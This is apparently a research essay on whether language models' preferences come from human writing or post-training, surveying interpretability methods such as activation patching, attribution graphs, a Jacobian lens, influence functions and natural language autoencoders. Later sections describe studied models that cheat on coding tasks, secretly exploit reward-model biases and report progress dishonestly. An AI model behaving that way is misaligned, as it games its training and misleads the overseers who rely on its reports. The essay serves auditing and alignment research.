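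Human writing explains the models' representation of valence better than post-training does. Developers have no obvious reason to teach a model the associations between Osgood's scales, such as that beautiful things are kind, and raters comparing two answers about tax law provide little evidence of them. Kozlowski and colleagues tested post-trained models, but they point out that word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from text alone, also produces a direction from bad to good. In Radwan's experiments, steering along the valence axis affected the base version of Mistral-7B about as much as the assistant version, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.45 between steering strength and the sentiment of the text.

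The case that the resemblance comes from human writing is weaker for choices. Hyperbolic discounting probably does come from writing, since raters seldom compare replies about delayed payments, but Mazeika and colleagues measured it only in models already trained as assistants. GPT-4o's neutrality between nationalities, when neutrality is an option, more likely comes from post-training, because human writing contains plenty of national favouritism.

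All these methods also start from human categories, such as pairs of opposites or named emotions, so they can detect a human-like scale but would miss a non-human one that existed as well. None of these studies had people choose between the same tasks or outcomes as the models. Ratings of valence are not a substitute, because people can find washing up unpleasant and still choose to do it. There is therefore considerably better evidence that models share people's sense of what is pleasant than that they share people's preferences.

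## How a preference could be traced to its source in training

Researchers can read a preference from Gemma's preference vector, but the vector doesn't show how the network computes that preference or which training texts it came from. To find the source, they have to work backwards through the network's layers, then through the stages of training, and finally to the training text.

### Following the computation

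*Activation patching* tests whether a choice depends on a particular activation. Researchers run the model on one prompt, save the activation at a chosen layer and token, and paste it into the same place while the model processes another prompt. If the choice switches to match the first prompt, the activation at that place carries information the choice depends on. *Ablation* removes something instead, such as the part of an activation along one direction.

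*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) used both methods on Gemma-2-9B, an older and smaller assistant from Google. The model had to pick 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. In some prompts picking 3 also brought pain, and in others picking 2 brought pleasure. The model almost never picked 3 when it brought pain, and it often gave up a point to pick 2 when it brought pleasure. The logit for "2" minus the logit for "3" averaged 1.25, which corresponds to a 78% chance of "2" if "2" and "3" are the only possible answers.

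They intervened at the prompt's last token in layer 15, the deepest layer they studied. Replacing the activation there with the average for either pain prompts or pleasure prompts changed nothing. Ablating the direction from pain to pleasure lowered the probability of "2" only to about 75%. Steering along that direction moved the probability between 42% and 90%, but only at very large strengths, and at layer 13 steering had the opposite effect.

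These weak effects may be due to which layers the researchers patched. In Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues could reverse a choice by copying the closing token's activation at layers 28 to 34, about halfway through the network. The same depth in Gemma-2-9B is roughly layers 19 to 23 of 42, but Bianco and Shiller stopped at the sixteenth layer. Before that depth, the relevant information may still be at earlier tokens, where later layers can read it. The task also suits patching poorly, because pain on 3 and pleasure on 2 both favour answering "2", and replacing one state with the other need not change the answer. Attaching pain to each number in turn would fix this.

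Patching shows which places in the network matter, and *circuit tracing* tries to show what the network does between them. Researchers break activations into features, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and use gradients to estimate how much each earlier feature raised or lowered a later quantity. The resulting map is called an *attribution graph*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used one to explain why Claude Opus 4.6 answered 491 to a sum after a rigged tool had returned 492. A feature for "ends in 91", from the model's own earlier calculation, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's output.

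Researchers could trace a preference by building an attribution graph that explains the reading along the preference vector. Suppose that, on a request for a forged contract, a forgery feature is active at 3 and lowers the reading by 0.8 per unit, while a legal-drafting feature is active at 2 and raises it by 0.5 per unit. Together they lower the reading by 1.4 (−2.4 + 1.0). Graphs for several hundred tasks would show whether forgery and tedium affect the reading through the same intermediate features or separate ones, which steering can't reveal. However, each graph covers a single prompt, treats the network as roughly linear around that prompt, and misses whatever the features don't capture.

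Tracing a direction's connections forwards through the network may be useful too. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports, as a preliminary result, that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. The same analysis might explain why steering with a preference direction works in Gemma but not in Qwen-3.5-122B.

### Comparing a model with its earlier selves

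Berg and Kaiser followed a valence vector through OLMo's post-training and found that the vector barely changed while its influence on choices grew. Some developers of open models also publish checkpoints from pre-training, so researchers could look for the moment when a preference direction first appears. At each checkpoint, they would need to test both the finished model's probe, unchanged, and a newly fitted one. Early in training, a network may store the same information along a different direction, where only the newly fitted probe would find it. If both probes fail, the information is probably not there yet, at least in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

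Researchers can also give a base model and its post-trained version the same text and look for differences that they did not specify in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, does this with a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, the researchers estimate how a small change in the activation h would change the network's final activations, at that token and later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

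J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying an activation by J and passing the result through the output layer gives a ranked list of words. These are the words the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, whether or not the model says them this time.

In one example, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. At the word "is", partway through that remark, the lens on the post-trained model gave "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a normal dose, it gave "safe". On the base model, it gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Both models then wrote similar replies, so the base model could produce the Assistant's reaction but did not represent it as early.

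To test preferences, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or lower food costs. They then wrote the opening of its reply so that it picked the option it liked less. The lens showed a strong "BUT" right after the words "Option A" or "Option B". This signal was much weaker in the base model, and also when the opening picked the preferred option, misstated a fact, or gave another person a preference that didn't suit them. Sonnet 4.5 almost never voiced the objection. It argued for the option it had been made to pick in 88% of cases, but defended the errors about facts and other people only 3% of the time.

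This suggests that post-training makes the network register when the Assistant acts against its own preferences. It is weaker evidence that post-training created those preferences. The researchers measured the preferences in the post-trained model, and the base model may not have registered a conflict because it ranked the options differently. A fairer comparison would use pairs of options that both models rank the same way.

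The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards the noisiest data and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Outsiders can't inspect Claude, but they could repeat the comparison on open models, possibly quite small ones. The forum post *small models have a global workspace* reports that a base model with 1.7 billion parameters has the kind of structure that the lens detects.

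### Estimating which texts mattered

An *influence function* estimates how a model would have differed without a particular training example, and does so without retraining the model. Let f be any quantity the model computes, such as its log-odds of choosing a limerick over a forged contract. Removing example z changes f by about

Δf ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the penalty on that example, or how hard the example pushes on each parameter. H measures how firmly the training data as a whole hold the parameters in place, and ∇f measures how f changes with them. Suppose a model has one parameter, the example's gradient is −2, H is 1,000, and f rises by 3 for each unit increase in the parameter. Removing the example would change the parameter by −2 / 1,000 = −0.002 and f by 3 × −0.002 = −0.006.

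For Gemma-3-27B, H would have more than 10²⁰ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) says the original method takes too much computation for large language models and points to newer ones, including MAGIC, which works backwards through the whole training process. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses interpretability to make attribution more accurate with less computation. To study preferences, researchers could let f be the reading along the preference vector and estimate which training texts move a task up or down the scale.

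Some of this work concerns values. *Assert, don't describe* cites a 2026 study of Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates, which found that the edits influenced language models' predictions. Concrete statements of companies' commitments had more total influence than scorecards rating the companies. The total also depends on how much text there is of each kind, so this doesn't show that a single concrete sentence has more influence than a single evaluative one.

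Attribution may trace a preference more easily to a few texts than to many. If 100,000 reviews all imply that broken products are bad, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets an influence near zero. Adding up the estimates helps only partly, because the formula assumes a small change and removing every review would be a large one. A preference learned from human writing in general would probably be spread across many texts in the same way. One learned from a few hundred post-training examples would be much easier to trace, so a search for the most influential texts could favour the view that preferences come from post-training even if that view were wrong.

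### Changing the text and retraining

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the training text and retraining, as Tice and colleagues did with descriptions of AI systems behaving badly. *Assert, don't describe* trained a model on different descriptions of the same scenarios involving animals. Evaluative and moralising descriptions shifted the model's reasoning about animal welfare more than concrete sensory ones did. This result fits the idea that models learn values from the judgements people write down, though the study covered one topic and added only a small amount of text.

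An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examined how training data changed the internal representations of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its developers first trained it on invented documents describing such cheats, then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. When the model had been trained only on the documents, the Jacobian lens already showed words like "fake" and "secretly" on ordinary coding requests. Reinforcement learning strengthened this signal. Training on text can therefore introduce a concept into the Assistant's processing without any reward, although having the concept is not the same as having a preference.

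The second experiment traced the effect of training data through to behaviour. Researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on answers that drew on Anthropic's ethical principles. They then tested it on uninterrupted tasks in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" now ranked higher in the lens, and ablating the directions for 176 such words raised the score back to 0.22, while the same ablation left the original model's score at 0.25. So the new data strengthened particular directions, and those directions account for most of the improvement. The experiment shows that researchers can trace these steps when they introduce the cause themselves, but with an existing preference they have to find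 the cause first.

### Turning activations into text

A *natural language autoencoder* can suggest where to look for a preference's source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a language model together. One writes a short description of an activation and is rewarded when the other can accurately rebuild the activation from that description alone. Before this, both copies learn from text summaries, because otherwise the first one writes nonsense. The finished autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variation in activations.

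One of these descriptions led the team to a fault in the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed it treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied, often without good evidence. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples.

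They also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with some odd preferences, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Its pre-training had included invented documents about a study of 52 biases in reward models, and its post-training had taught it to exploit most of them secretly. An AI agent was then asked to find the root cause. With the autoencoder, agents could succeed without seeing any of the training data, because descriptions of the model's activations identified the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. This is probably the closest anyone has come to tracing an unexplained preference back to pre-training text. It was a favourable case because a single set of documents stated the cause outright, and no such documents were written about Gemma's preference for mathematics.

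The descriptions also contain many false details. They are more reliable about themes than specifics, and more reliable when a claim recurs across neighbouring tokens. The describing model starts as a copy of the model under study, so it might add inferences that the activation does not contain. The choice of layer also matters. An autoencoder trained on a later layer of the Haiku model revealed individual biases but not their common cause. The method shows what an activation contains, not how it was produced. Training an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, so researchers could apply the method to the model with the best-studied preference vector. They could check whether the descriptions of a task mention that the Assistant would enjoy it, or only what the task is about.

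Interpretability teams at two large laboratories have shifted towards practical work of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could improve safety within 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Some researchers still defend work on the mechanisms themselves. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most individual neurons are understandable even in very large models, and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. If so, tracing a preference neuron by neuron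 may be easier than it now looks.

### A study that could separate the four views

The most informative experiment would change only the preferences that human writers express in the training text. It needs a fully open training recipe, such as OLMo's, and web text from before late 2022, when chatbot conversations were still rare.

Researchers would choose 40 everyday activities that people have clear opinions about but that post-training data can easily leave out, such as birdwatching, beekeeping, ironing and filling in tax forms. For 20 of them, a language model would rewrite every passage that expresses an opinion about the activity, producing three versions of the training text. The first version would paraphrase the passages but keep the opinions. The second would reverse the opinions, so that a writer who enjoyed birdwatching now dreads it. The third would keep the facts and remove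 the opinions. Passages about the other 20 activities would stay unchanged.

Training one model with 1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion on a trillion tokens of each of the three versions would produce six base models. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this would take about 100,000 H100 GPU-hours, which is expensive, but a large academic project could afford it. All six models would then get the same post-training, which would not mention the 40 activities. A second copy of each would also learn from 5,000 comparisons that favour ten randomly chosen activities from the rewritten set.

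The researchers would have the models choose between pairs of tasks, showing each pair in both orders, with and without a "no preference" option, and then have them carry out the tasks they chose. At each checkpoint, they would fit a probe to the finished Assistant's utilities for unrelated tasks, then apply it to tasks about the 40 activities. They would also steer along the probe's direction at every depth and fit control probes to random utilities. Base models would make their choices inside a short story, a format found in their training data.

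| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | The Assistant's ranking of the rewritten activities reverses with the text, and the base model's readings reverse first | All three versions of the text lead to the same ranking |
| Post-training | The text makes little difference, and the added comparisons set the ranking | The ranking follows the text although post-training never mentioned the activities |
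| Simple structure | The probe fitted on unrelated tasks predicts reversed tastes as well as ordinary ones | Reversed tastes need a separate probe |
| Measurement | Rankings depend on the answer format, and control probes do about as well as real ones | Choices, probe readings and steering effects all reverse together |

The first and third predictions could both come true. The most interesting result might be that the finished Assistant's ranking reverses but the base model's readings do not. That would mean the base model had learned only what people say about birdwatching, and post-training had turned that into a preference. It would also settle how to interpret the probe on pretrained Gemma, which predicted the Assistant's choices fairly well but may have relied on purely descriptive features.

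Because the researchers would know which passages they had changed, they could also check whether influence functions identify those passages. The reversal would never be complete, because the text would still describe people booking birdwatching holidays, which implies that they enjoy birdwatching. A model with 7 billion parameters may also choose too inconsistently for its rankings to mean much. The researchers could check this with a pilot on an existing open model of that size, trained on a similar amount of text, before rewriting a trillion tokens.
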